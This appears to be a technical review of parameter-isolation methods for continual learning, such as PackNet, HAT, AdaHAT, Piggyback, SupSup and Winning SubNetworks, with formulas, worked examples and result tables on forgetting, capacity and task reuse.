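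| | Birds added first | Birds added last | New output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 22.30 | 29.69 | 36.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.59 | 28.62 | 29.97 |
| DenseNet-121 | 19.26 | 30.36 | 26.55 |

On DenseNet-121, the bird task would have done better with just a new output layer on the original ImageNet network. Under PackNet, it also had to use the frozen weights of the four tasks before it, and these probably distorted the ImageNet features that would have helped. A shortage of free weights cannot explain the result by itself, because adding only an output layer uses none of them.

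*Compacting, Picking and Growing for Unforgetting Continual Learning* (Hung, Tu and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for both causes. The researchers divided CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, into 20 tasks and trained PackNet on them in sequence. On the first five tasks, PackNet's average accuracy was 76.2%, close to the 77.1% of separate networks trained from scratch. On the last five, it was 63.1%, compared with 76.8% for the separate networks.

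Hung and colleagues then let the network grow to twice its size while each task still used all the old weights, and accuracy on the last five tasks rose to 75.5%. Their own method, which also learns which old weights each new task should use, reached 80.3% with a network only 1.5 times the original size. Lack of space therefore caused most of PackNet's loss, but making every new task use every old weight also lowered accuracy. They compare the old weights to "inertia" because, when few weights can still change, the many fixed ones slow learning and lead to worse solutions.

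### Why pruning whole filters failed

Isolating whole filters could let a network handle every task in one forward pass. If an old task's filters take no input from newer tasks' filters, their outputs stay the same whatever the network learns later. Mallya and Lazebnik tried this by removing entire filters from VGG-16 and zeroing the connections from those filters to the remaining ones.

About 30% of the filters (4,000 of 12,416) could be removed before accuracy on ImageNet fell substantially, which left room for only one added task. Of the removed filters, 3,730 were units in the fully connected layers near the output and only 270 were in the convolutional layers, although a separate test showed that new tasks gained most from retraining the convolutional layers.

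| | Classifier only | Filter pruning | Weight pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.70 | 29.33 |
| Birds | 36.76 | 35.73 | 24.23 |
| Cars | 56.42 | 34.78 | 16.00 |
| Flowers | 20.50 | 13.31 | 8.79 |

The 16.00% figure for cars comes from the experiment on task order. The paper's comparison of the two kinds of pruning gives 13.97% for the same setup. Filter pruning did far worse than either figure, and on birds it was hardly better than a new output layer.

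Pruning single weights worked because it could remove half the weights in every layer and still leave most filters in use. Removing a whole filter also removes its few important weights, and after ordinary training, very few convolutional filters could be removed without hurting performance on ImageNet. Larger units such as filters are easier to keep separate, but a network can lose few of them unless its training makes some redundant.

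Weight pruning has the opposite weakness, because it separates the weights for each task but not the neurons they feed into. *Avoiding Forgetting and Allowing Forward Transfer in Continual Learning via Sparse Networks* (2021) points out that connections for different tasks share neurons, which makes interference hard to reduce when no task label is available. *Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) also argues that continual learning needs few active neurons rather than few non-zero weights.

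Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019), in *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, showed that pruning whole neurons can work if training prepares the network for it. They penalised large weights during training, which left many neurons almost inactive, and then removed the neurons with the lowest average activity. They accepted a small, fixed loss of accuracy on each task to free more neurons. As in the filter experiment, they cut every connection from a free neuron to one in use, so later training could not affect old tasks.

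This network averaged 98.42% accuracy on ten versions of the MNIST digits, each with the pixels shuffled differently, compared with 98.48% for training on each task alone. The ten tasks used 18% of the neurons in the first hidden layer and 40% in the second, and the network could hold about 25 such tasks.

Natural images filled a small convolutional network much faster. The first task took up nearly all of its first two layers. When Golkar and colleagues allowed a loss of 1% per task, the network ran out of free neurons after the fourth task, and accuracy on later tasks fell sharply. With a 2% allowance, it lasted until the sixth and final task.

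## 2018: hard attention to the task blocks gradients with learned gates

Hard attention to the task (HAT) divides a network by whole units, as the neuron pruning of Golkar and colleagues does, but it learns which units each task needs while it trains the weights. A unit is a neuron or, in a convolutional layer, a filter. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) gave every unit a separate gate for each task. The gate lets the unit's output through when open and replaces it with zero when closed.

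This avoids two of PackNet's constraints. An engineer does not have to decide in advance what share of the weights each task keeps, and the gates for a new task can switch off old units that do not help it. Gates also take up little space. In the main experiment, each new task adds 4,544 gate values, one per gated unit, to a network with 7.1 million parameters.

### From embedding to gate

For each task t and layer l, HAT learns a list of numbers called a task embedding, e(l, t), with one number per unit. The gates are:

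a(l, t) = σ( s × e(l, t) )

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. HAT multiplies each unit's output by its gate. The output layer has no learned gates because each task has its own head.

The scale s controls how sharply the gates separate into open and closed. This table shows the gate for three embedding values as s grows.

| Embedding value | s = 0.005 | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 200 |
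|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.501 | 0.622 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| 0.0147 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.537 | 0.950 |
| −0.5 | 0.499 | 0.378 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

A gate that jumped straight from 0 to 1 would be flat on both sides of the jump, so training could not tell which way to move the embedding. HAT therefore starts each pass over the data with soft gates and hardens them batch by batch:

s = 1/s_max + (s_max − 1/s_max) × (b − 1) / (B − 1)

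Here b is the index of the current batch and B is the number of batches in the pass. With the paper's default of s_max = 200, s starts each pass at 0.005, where every gate is about half open. It rises to 200 by the end of the pass, where nearly all gates are close to 0 or 1. At test time, s stays at s_max.

In early experiments, the changing scale made the embeddings' gradients so weak that the embeddings hardly changed. Serrà and colleagues corrected this by dividing each embedding's gradient by the slope of the current gate and multiplying it by s_max times the slope of an ordinary sigmoid. Raising the embeddings' learning rate by a factor of 10 to 50 worked almost as well but added another setting to tune.

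*HAT-CL* (Duan, 2023), a software library for HAT, addressed another difficulty. If a useful unit starts with poor random weights, training may close its gate before the weights improve. Duan started all the embeddings at 1 and began each pass with hard gates, then softened and hardened them again, so that the weights could adjust first. In a toy problem where only three of five inputs were useful, this reduced the average time to find the right gates from 338.5 batches to 25.

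### The gradient rule

After each task, HAT updates a record of which units the tasks so far have used:

a(l, ≤t) = the larger of a(l, t) and a(l, ≤t − 1), for each unit

The record starts at zero, and a value near 1 means that at least one task has claimed the unit. The values never fall.

A weight connects a sending unit j in one layer to a receiving unit i in the next. While the network trains on a new task, HAT changes each weight's gradient as follows:

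New gradient = [1 − min( a(l, i, ≤t), a(l − 1, j, ≤t) )] × old gradient

The smaller of the two accumulated gates therefore determines how much of the gradient HAT blocks. Suppose three weights each have a gradient of 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.05, the paper's initial value.

| Weight | Sending unit's gate | Receiving unit's gate | Factor | Size of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends claimed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
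| One end claimed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Both ends claimed, one gate at 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The first weight cannot change. The second can change freely because the receiving unit's gate is closed on every old task, so the unit outputs zero whatever the weight is. If the sending unit were the unclaimed one, it would send zero on every old task, so the weight would have no effect on those tasks either. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) makes the same point about units whose gates are zero.

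The second weight also lets a new unit take input from an old one, much as a lateral connection does in a progressive network, so deleting the old unit may affect the new one.

The third weight changes in steps a twentieth of the normal size. Twenty such steps in the same direction add up to one ordinary step, and training takes thousands of steps, so performance on the old task can gradually drift. A later task's data can also leave a trace in an earlier task's weights, so the tasks are not completely isolated.

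With s_max = 200, a gate ends at 0.95 only if its embedding value is about 0.0147. With s_max = 10, a value of about 0.29 gives the same gate, so many more units are likely to be only partly protected. Serrà and colleagues treat s_max as a way to trade protection for flexibility. They also tried raising s to infinity, which makes the gates exactly 0 or 1 and prevents forgetting, but this performed worse overall.

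The rule also freezes some weights that no task uses. If task 1 uses only a weight's sending unit and task 2 uses only its receiving unit, both accumulated gates are 1 and HAT freezes the weight, even though neither task opens both gates. Suppose two tasks use different units, each using 30% of the units in each of two neighbouring layers. Each task uses 9% of the weights between those layers, or 18% in total, but HAT freezes 36%.

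### A penalty for using free units

Without some restraint, the first task could open every gate and leave no room for later ones. HAT therefore adds a penalty, c × R, to the loss:

R = the sum of a(i, t) × (1 − a(i, <t)) / the sum of (1 − a(i, <t)), over all gated units i

Here a(i, <t) is the accumulated gate from earlier tasks. When all gates are 0 or 1, R is the share of free units that the new task uses. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty and is 0.5 by default.

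Suppose a network has ten units, earlier tasks use four of them, and a new task will use five. If the new task uses three old units and two free ones, R is 2/6 and the penalty is 0.17. If it uses five free ones, R is 5/6 and the penalty is 0.42. Reusing old units adds nothing to the penalty. Serrà and colleagues first tried penalising every open gate equally, but the results were slightly worse.

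The penalty saves capacity partly by encouraging tasks to share units, which makes it harder to delete one task without affecting others.

HAT could learn some tasks with very few weights. When Serrà and colleagues trained it on single datasets with a stronger penalty, it used 1.2% of the network's weights for MNIST and lost 0.1 points of accuracy. It used 13.9% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gained 0.9 points. It used 21.4% for CIFAR-100 and lost 3.6 points. Mallya and Lazebnik had freed far less of VGG-16 by removing filters, but they pruned only after ordinary training. HAT trains the weights and gates together, so the network can adapt to having fewer units. HAT's datasets were also much easier than ImageNet.

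### Eight datasets in random order

The main experiment used eight image datasets as tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothes), NotMNIST (letters), SVHN (house numbers), FaceScrub (faces) and TrafficSigns. Serrà and colleagues ran the sequence ten times, in a new random order each time. All methods used versions of the same network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, and each version had 7.1 million parameters.

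The datasets differ in difficulty, so Serrà and colleagues defined a forgetting ratio, which puts accuracy on a common scale:

Forgetting ratio = (A − A_R) / (A_J − A_R) − 1

A is the network's current accuracy on a task. A_R is the accuracy of guessing from the class frequencies, and A_J is the accuracy of a network trained on all the tasks so far together. A ratio of 0 means the network does as well as joint training, and −1 means it does no better than guessing. With A = 82%, A_R = 10% and A_J = 90%, the ratio is 72/80 − 1 = −0.10. The table gives the average over all tasks learned so far, with the standard deviation across the ten runs in brackets.

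| | After two tasks | After eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.07 (0.02) |
| Progressive networks | −0.11 (0.10) | −0.11 (0.01) |
| PathNet | −0.09 (0.16) | −0.17 (0.23) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.08 (0.06) | −0.25 (0.03) |
| Ordinary sequential training | −0.20 (0.08) | −0.66 (0.03) |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for HAT, −0.03 after two tasks and −0.06 after eight. HAT is ahead with either set of figures. Its lead after two tasks is small compared with the variation between runs, but its advantage over progressive networks after eight is clear.

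The forgetting ratio also falls when a network never learned a task well. Progressive networks scored −0.10 after the first task, when they had nothing to forget. They had to split 7.1 million parameters among eight columns, so each column was small. PathNet also forgets nothing, and its score fell because it had trouble learning tasks after the first two. Elastic weight consolidation started at zero, so its decline probably reflects actual forgetting.

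The fixed size therefore favours HAT, which divides capacity as tasks arrive, over progressive networks, which are designed to add capacity for each task. It is still a fair test when memory is limited. HAT also trained faster, taking 2.2 hours for all eight tasks, compared with 3.9 for elastic weight consolidation, 4.5 for PathNet and 6.0 for progressive networks.

HAT's accuracy depended on having enough units. On ten versions of MNIST with differently shuffled pixels, it averaged 98.6% with 2,000 units in each hidden layer, 97.4% with 500 and 91.6% with 100.

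### How much the tasks shared

The accumulated gates also give an estimate of how much of the network's capacity the tasks have used so far. To measure reuse, Serrà and colleagues calculated the percentage of an earlier task's weights that a later task used again.

In one sequence, which began with FaceScrub and ended with FashionMNIST, the overlap across all eight tasks was 0.4%. Even with an overlap this low, smaller groups of tasks could share many weights. If each task used a random half of the weights, the expected overlap across all eight would also be 0.4% (0.5^8 ≈ 0.0039), but any two tasks would share half of each other's weights, and less than 1% of a task's weights would belong to it alone.

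For deletion, the relevant figure is the share of a task's weights that no other task uses.

### What happens when the units run out

HAT freezes more of the network as tasks arrive because accumulated gates never fall. The penalty slows the freezing but cannot reverse it. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) describes capacity as exhausted when every accumulated gate in every layer is 1, and notes that an engineer can add new units.

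Wang, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *AdaHAT*, looked for a way to keep learning new tasks without enlarging the network. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 256, 100 and 64 units, on 50 versions of MNIST with shuffled pixels. HAT was slightly ahead of the other methods until about the eighth task, when it had used up nearly all its free capacity. Its average accuracy then fell steeply because it could no longer learn new tasks well. The figures here come from the version of the paper posted in 2026.

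Their settings probably made this point come earlier. They set c to 0.1, the bottom of the range that Serrà and colleagues recommended, so the penalty for using more units was weak.

AdaHAT allows small changes to the weights that HAT would freeze. It replaces the accumulated maximum with a sum, so each unit's value is roughly the number of old tasks that use it. For each weight, let n be the smaller of the two sums at its ends. AdaHAT multiplies the weight's gradient by:

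r / (n + r), where r = α / (R + ε)

R is the same measure as in HAT's penalty, and Wang and colleagues set α to 0.000001 and ε to 0.1. A weight with n = 0 has a factor of 1, so it trains normally. When no free units are left, R is 0 and r is 0.00001. A weight used by one old task then receives about 1/100,000 of its gradient, and a weight used by five receives about 1/500,000. While the new task is still taking free units, R is larger and these factors are even smaller, so AdaHAT behaves almost like HAT.

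The effect was large, even though these factors make the changes look negligible. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's steps to the recent size of its gradients and can therefore undo much of a constant reduction in them.

The next table gives their results after 20 shuffled-pixel tasks, averaged over five runs. The last column compares the network's accuracy on each new task, measured just after learning it, with the accuracy of a separate network trained only on that task. Wang and colleagues call this forward transfer, but it differs from both formulas given earlier. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

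| | Average final accuracy | Backward transfer | Gap to a separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 67.64 | −0.11 | −30.54 |
| AdaHAT | 79.90 | −14.68 | −2.49 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.25 | −42.04 | −8.86 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 32.62 | −68.10 | 0.10 |

HAT kept what it had learned but was about 30 points less accurate on new tasks than separate networks. AdaHAT nearly closed that gap and raised average accuracy by 12 points, but it lost an average of 14.68 points on earlier tasks. That is about a fifth of the loss from ordinary sequential training, so AdaHAT kept most of HAT's protection. But it weakened containment, because data from every later task can change an earlier task's weights.

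The size of the updates needed careful tuning. With α ten times larger, forgetting increased and average accuracy fell significantly. With α ten times smaller, AdaHAT did well at first but declined after about 15 tasks.

Wang and colleagues argue that the updates help only if they take account of how many tasks use a weight and how much capacity is left. As a control, they gave every old weight the same factor of one millionth, and average accuracy was 68.08%, barely above HAT's. But the results for this control are inconsistent, because they also report almost no forgetting and a gap to separate networks of only 1.39 points, which would put average accuracy near 96%. A test on 50 tasks is more informative. Removing either kind of information made AdaHAT worse, but both reduced versions still beat HAT, so most of the benefit may come from allowing old weights to change at all.

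Wang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks and trained a ResNet-18 image network on them. HAT failed to protect even the old tasks, with a backward transfer of −45.59 points, not far from the −54.00 of ordinary training. AdaHAT had a better forgetting ratio than HAT (−0.62 against −0.75), but both were poor.

Batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 uses throughout, is a plausible cause of this forgetting. Its running averages change without any gradient, so HAT's gradient rule cannot protect them, whereas PackNet froze them. Running out of free units cannot explain the forgetting, because a full HAT network should learn new tasks badly without forgetting old ones.

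Duan trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, and gave each task its own batch-normalisation layers. Accuracy on the first task was 99.65% when the network learned it and was the same after each of the other four. Accuracy on the second, third and fourth tasks did not fall by even 0.01 percentage points.

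## 2018 to 2022: Piggyback and other learned masks

PackNet and HAT train part of the network on every new task, so they run short of free weights or units as tasks accumulate. Piggyback avoids this by never changing the weights. Mallya and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, which they call the backbone, and for each new task learned a separate mask that switches off some of the backbone's weights. Adding a mask cannot affect any earlier task, and there is no limit on the number of tasks. The order of the tasks also makes no difference, although it does with PackNet.

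### How Piggyback learns a mask

Like HAT, Piggyback learns its masks through real numbers that training can adjust gradually. Each weight w has a score r, which sets the mask value m:

m = 1 if r ≥ 0.005, otherwise m = 0

Output of a unit = the sum of w × m × x over its inputs x

All scores start at 0.01, so every weight is on and training begins with the unmodified backbone. A hard threshold gives no useful gradient, which is why HAT softens its gates during training. Piggyback keeps the threshold hard and computes the gradient as if it were not there:

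Gradient for r = gradient for the unit's output × w × x

This shortcut is called the straight-through estimator. The formula does not contain m, so a weight that is switched off still gets a gradient and can be switched back on.

A unit with weights 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1 and inputs 1, 1, 2 and 1 outputs 1.0 without a mask. Suppose task A needs a lower output and task B a higher one, so that the gradient for the output is 1 for A and −1 for B. The table shows one step of training for each task, with a learning rate of 0.01.

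| | 1st weight | 2nd weight | 3rd weight | 4th weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Scores for task A | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.000 | |
| Weights under mask A | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Scores for task B | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.000 | 0.020 | |
| Weights under mask B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The same four weights now give −0.9 for one task and 2.0 for the other. Four weights allow 16 masks, but none of these masks can enlarge a weight or reverse its sign. Mallya and colleagues also tried masks that could include −1, which reverses a weight's sign, and got about the same results.

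After training on a task, Piggyback discards the scores and keeps only the mask. The mask takes one bit for each 32-bit weight, so each task adds about 3% to the size of the backbone. VGG-16 with five masks takes up 621 MB, compared with 3,222 MB for six separate networks. However, 32 masks take up as much space as the backbone, whereas PackNet would need only 5 bits per weight to label 32 tasks.

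### Accuracy on five added tasks

Mallya and colleagues compared Piggyback with separate networks, each fine-tuned on one task. The table gives the percentage of images that each method misclassified, with Piggyback first.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 20.99 / 21.30 | 18.41 / 17.17 | 19.50 / 18.08 |
| Cars | 11.87 / 12.49 | 10.38 / 8.17 | 10.87 / 8.64 |
| Flowers | 7.19 / 7.35 | 5.23 / 3.44 | 5.31 / 3.49 |
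| Paintings (WikiArt) | 29.91 / 29.84 | 28.67 / 24.40 | 29.56 / 23.59 |
| Sketches | 22.70 / 23.54 | 20.09 / 19.22 | 20.30 / 19.48 |

On VGG-16, Piggyback was slightly ahead on four tasks and level on the fifth. Mallya and colleagues think masking protects against overfitting because a mask can make only limited changes. On the two deeper networks, Piggyback was behind on every task, by an average of 2.1 points on ResNet-50 and 2.5 on DenseNet-121.

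The paintings account for much of that, with gaps of 4.3 and 6.0 points. The networks rescaled their activations with batch-normalisation values learned on ImageNet photographs, which suit paintings less well. When Mallya and colleagues trained separate values for the paintings, the error fell to 25.92% on ResNet-50 and 25.90% on DenseNet-121. This closed a little over three fifths of the gap and took about 1 MB of extra storage. The same change reduced the error on sketches by less than 0.3 points.

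Piggyback scored 2,838 points on the Visual Decathlon, a public challenge with ten image datasets, using 1.28 times the parameters of a single network. Ten separately fine-tuned networks scored 2,500. The best rival method scored 2,851 but used 2.17 times the parameters of a single network.

### How much the backbone contributes

A mask can only remove connections from a network that already exists, so its success should depend on what that network contains. Mallya and colleagues tested this by learning masks on three versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet, one trained on the scene photographs of Places365, and one with random weights. The last column of the table is a baseline from another of their experiments, in which the ImageNet backbone gets a new output layer but no mask. All figures are error percentages.

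| | Mask on ImageNet backbone | Mask on Places365 backbone | Mask on random backbone | ImageNet backbone, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.41 | 28.50 | 66.24 | 29.97 |
| Cars | 10.38 | 13.70 | 77.79 | 47.20 |
| Flowers | 5.23 | 10.92 | 71.17 | 14.01 |
| Paintings | 28.67 | 31.24 | 64.74 | 44.40 |
| Sketches | 20.09 | 23.17 | 43.75 | 49.14 |
| ImageNet | – | 32.56 | 71.48 | 23.84 |
| Places365 | 45.17 | – | 60.41 | – |

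The random backbone contains no knowledge of images, yet with a mask it identified 34% of the birds correctly. Guessing among the 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time. All of that ability came from the bird photographs, which were used to choose which weights to keep and to train the output layer. A mask therefore stores information about its task, and it can store a lot, since a mask for a ResNet-50 consists of about 25 million yes-or-no choices.

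With the ImageNet backbone, accuracy on birds rose from 34% to 82%, so most of the ability depends on features that the backbone already had. A mask for Places365 on the ImageNet backbone even slightly outperformed a network trained on Places365, which had an error of 45.39%. The reverse did not hold, although Places365 has more images. Mallya and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's greater variety, since it covers animals, plants and vehicles, while Places365 covers only scenes. Switching to the Places365 backbone lowered accuracy by 10 points on birds but only 3 on cars.

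How much the mask contributes relative to the backbone varies by task. On birds, the ImageNet backbone without a mask did far better than a mask on random weights, so deleting the bird mask would leave most of the ability in place. On sketches, which look least like photographs, the mask on random weights did better than the unmasked backbone.

Masks alone can probably do better than the random column suggests. The small datasets are hard to learn from scratch by any method, though this cannot explain the 71.48% error on a dataset as large as ImageNet. The training recipe may also have hurt the results, because Mallya and colleagues designed it for pretrained backbones, and later researchers got much better results from random weights.

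The masks also switched off different proportions of the weights in VGG-16: 4.5% for flowers, 14.1% for birds, 34.1% for paintings and 43.5% for Places365. Most of the changes were in the later layers, and the flower and bird masks left the earliest layers almost untouched. These percentages depend partly on the threshold and the starting scores, but they show that the tasks share most of their weights. The flower and bird masks, for example, must have at least 81% of the network in common.

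Piggyback isolates tasks only in their masks, which limits transfer. Each task benefits from ImageNet pretraining, but Mallya and colleagues acknowledge that the added tasks cannot benefit from one another.

### Supermasks over random weights

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) builds its method, SupSup, on a random backbone. SupSup sets each weight at random to +c or −c, where c is a constant for the layer, and never changes it. Because the weights are not trained on any task, they are not biased toward the first one. The backbone also takes almost no storage, because a program can regenerate the weights from the random seed.

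A supermask is a mask that makes a random network perform well. To find one, SupSup gives each weight a score, trains the scores with the straight-through estimator and keeps a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Changing that percentage changes how sparse the masks are. For a very sparse mask, listing the positions of the weights that are on takes less space than storing a bit for every weight.

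Wortsman and colleagues tested SupSup on ImageNet, split into 100 tasks of ten classes each, and gave the network the task label. Using a separate ResNet-50 for each task gave an average accuracy of 92.55% and took 10.2 GB. SupSup reached 89.58% with 195 MB and 86.37% with 65.5 MB. The smaller version stores all 100 tasks in less space than a single ResNet-50, which takes 102 MB.

They also let earlier tasks help later ones by starting each new task's scores from the average of all the earlier masks instead of from random values. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, this raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.66%, about the same as separate networks. But starting from the average gives up containment, because the new mask may keep traces of earlier tasks' data, like the weight in the opening example that started as a copy of another task's weight.

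### Finding the right mask without a label

Piggyback needs a task label to pick the mask. SupSup can often do without one, on the assumption that the right mask will give a more confident answer than the wrong ones. It measures confidence by entropy:

H = −(the sum of p × log p over all possible answers)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to an answer. With two possible answers, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.20 when they are 0.95 and 0.05.

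Trying 2,500 masks one at a time would take 2,500 passes through the network. SupSup instead blends all k masks into one:

Blended mask = α(1) × M(1) + … + α(k) × M(k), with every α starting at 1/k

It runs the input through the network once with this blend and calculates how the entropy would change if each α grew slightly. It then picks the task whose α would reduce the entropy fastest. When tasks are hard to tell apart, a slower version discards the less promising half of the masks, blends the rest again and repeats until one mask is left. With 2,500 tasks, this takes about 12 rounds.

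Wortsman and colleagues tested the single-step version on 2,500 shuffled-pixel versions of MNIST. The network had to work out both the task and the digit from a single image. It was right 93.45% of the time, compared with 94.71% for separate networks. They also tested the slower version on 36 tasks in which the digits were rotated by steps of 10 degrees. Given 128 images from the same task at once, it reached 96.13% accuracy.

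The digits need only ten output units, but a larger network scored 57.03% after 250 tasks with 25 outputs and 95.66% with 200. The spare outputs help because each mask learns to keep them low on images from its own task but does so less reliably on images from other tasks, which makes a wrong mask easier to spot.

SupSup can also train without task labels. Every 100 batches, it checks whether any existing mask stands out for the current data, and if none does, it starts a new one. After 2,000 tasks, this was as accurate as training with task labels. By the end, when it had reached a limit of 2,500 masks, it was about a percentage point less accurate.

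Shuffled digits are a favourable case, since the tasks are equally hard and share almost nothing. Wortsman and colleagues report that task inference fails on more difficult and varied problems, where a network can be very confident when using the wrong mask. They supplied the task label for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. *Continual Learning* (2023) later applied the single-step rule to video and reports that it identified every task correctly, but the general problem of overconfidence remains.

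Storage for the masks still grows with every task. Wortsman and colleagues instead stored them all in a Hopfield network, a fixed-size memory that recovers a stored pattern from a rough starting point. This method averaged 97.43% accuracy on five small digit tasks. But the masks overlap in that memory, so an operator could no longer delete one by erasing a file.

### Winning SubNetworks: choosing which old weights to reuse

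Masks over fixed weights leave out the most powerful part of learning, which is changing the weights. Kang, Mina and colleagues (2022) trained the weights and the masks together in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks*. The term "winning subnetworks" comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks, or winning tickets, that can perform as well as the whole.

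Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, set out the method in detail. Each weight has a value and a score. A task uses the c% of weights in each layer with the highest scores, whether they are old or new. The weights then change as follows:

New weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient × (1 − M)

M is 1 for weights that any earlier task has used and 0 for the rest, and weights with M = 1 are frozen. The scores keep changing for all weights, so training on a new task can select the old weights that help with it.

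Suppose a layer has ten weights and each task may use four. Task 1 uses weights 1 to 4. Task 2 might use weights 1, 2, 5 and 6, keeping 1 and 2 as they are and training 5 and 6. Under PackNet, task 2 would also have to use weights 3 and 4, and under Piggyback it could not train any weights. After task 2, six weights are frozen and four are free.

The next table compares average accuracy in percent. The supermasks are SupSup's, over random weights.

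| | Tasks | Winning SubNetworks | PackNet | Supermasks | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled MNIST | 10 | 96.41 | 96.37 | 96.31 | 97.37 |
| Five image datasets | 5 | 93.41 | 92.81 | 93.28 | 93.44 |
| CIFAR-100, grouped by theme | 20 | 61.79 | 58.78 | 61.70 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 40 | 71.96 | 55.46 | 59.60 | – |
| Omniglot characters, rotated | 100 | 87.28 | 30.70 | 58.14 | 82.13 |

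The three methods perform similarly when there are few tasks or the tasks have little in common. Winning SubNetworks does better than the other two on the two longest sequences, and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, it also beats separate networks. Kang and colleagues picked the best of six subnetwork sizes for each dataset, which slightly inflates the method's results, but even its worst size beat PackNet and the supermasks on the two longest sequences.

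Small subnetworks did best on TinyImageNet. Accuracy was 71.96% when each task used 10% of the weights and 67.18% when each used 70%, probably because large subnetworks leave later tasks with few weights to train.

PackNet may have done badly on Omniglot because it ran short of free weights, a problem Hung and colleagues had already found with only 20 tasks. Kang and colleagues suggest instead that PackNet does not reuse weights, although the characters share lines and curves. That explanation is less likely because PackNet reuses every old weight, as their own diagram of the methods shows.

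On TinyImageNet, Kang and colleagues report that Winning SubNetworks is 49% of the size of the original network, including compressed masks, and that PackNet is 189%. The PackNet figure appears to include a full uncompressed mask for each of the 40 tasks, but PackNet needs only about 6 bits per weight to label which task the weight belongs to. Storing only those labels instead of the masks would reduce its size to roughly 82%, still larger than Winning SubNetworks but by much less.

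Kang and colleagues tested how much the tasks relied on each other by switching off the old weights that each TinyImageNet task had reused. Accuracy fell severely, and the first convolutional layer was the most sensitive. By about the seventh task, the weights already in use seemed to be enough for new tasks. The method's accuracy therefore depends partly on selective reuse, so deleting an early task's weights would damage many later tasks.

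*SPARS* still lists SupSup and Winning SubNetworks among the isolation methods, alongside newer variants designed to keep redundant weights out of each subnetwork. *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (2026) combines task masks with a detector of similar tasks, and aims to make learning later tasks improve performance on earlier ones too. To the extent that this works, performance on an old task also depends on data that arrived after it.

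### Masks on transformers since 2025

Most of these experiments used small image networks. Language models are transformers with billions of weights, trained on far broader data than ImageNet, and recent results suggest that masks add even less to them.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) learned masks for models that answer questions about pictures. They froze the pretrained weights, as Piggyback does, and fixed the share of weights to remove. The table gives scores on GQA, a test of questions about photographs.

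| Language model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Mask only | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.7 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 0.05% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 1% |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.6 | 60.2 | 61.5 | 3% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 2.3 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 0.1% |

In the smallest model, removing 0.05% of the weights improved the score slightly more than retraining did. Such a small change can hardly have created the ability from nothing, so most of it must already have been in the pretrained weights. The very low scores before training may partly reflect answers in the wrong form, which would be quick to correct. The score was sensitive to the share of weights removed, though, and fell to 53.0 when that share was 0.1%.

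For their main results, Zhang and colleagues used soft masks, which multiply each weight by a number between 0 and 1. A model with 14 billion parameters scored 66.5 on GQA with a soft mask and 65.6 with full fine-tuning. An engineer can multiply a single task's mask into the weights and store nothing extra, but supporting many tasks means storing a number per covered weight for each task, which loses the storage advantage of Piggyback's one bit per weight.

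A mask can also be added after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, fully fine-tuned language models and then learned a binary mask on the same data. The mask raised LLaMA3.1-8B's score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 65.6, while further fine-tuning instead lowered it to 57.5. On grade-school mathematics the mask added only half a point. Deleting the mask would just restore the fine-tuned model, whose weights hold nearly everything learned from the task.

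Neither study trained a model on a sequence of tasks. *TSN-Affinity* (2026) does so with a transformer that learns control tasks from recorded data, using scores and masks much like those of Winning SubNetworks. A reuse setting controls whether a new task's mask can include weights used by earlier tasks, which stay frozen. With reuse off, the mask can include only unused weights, so no two tasks' masks overlap.

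## How well isolation held up in later tests

Most of the results so far come from each method's inventors, who picked the tasks and tuned the settings. De Lange and colleagues ran a more neutral test for their survey. They compared eleven methods, including PackNet and HAT, on the same task sequences and gave every method the task label.

### Eleven methods under the same rules

Their main dataset was Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They split it at random into ten tasks of 20 classes each, so guessing would score 5%. The standard network was a small relative of VGG-16 with 3.5 million parameters.

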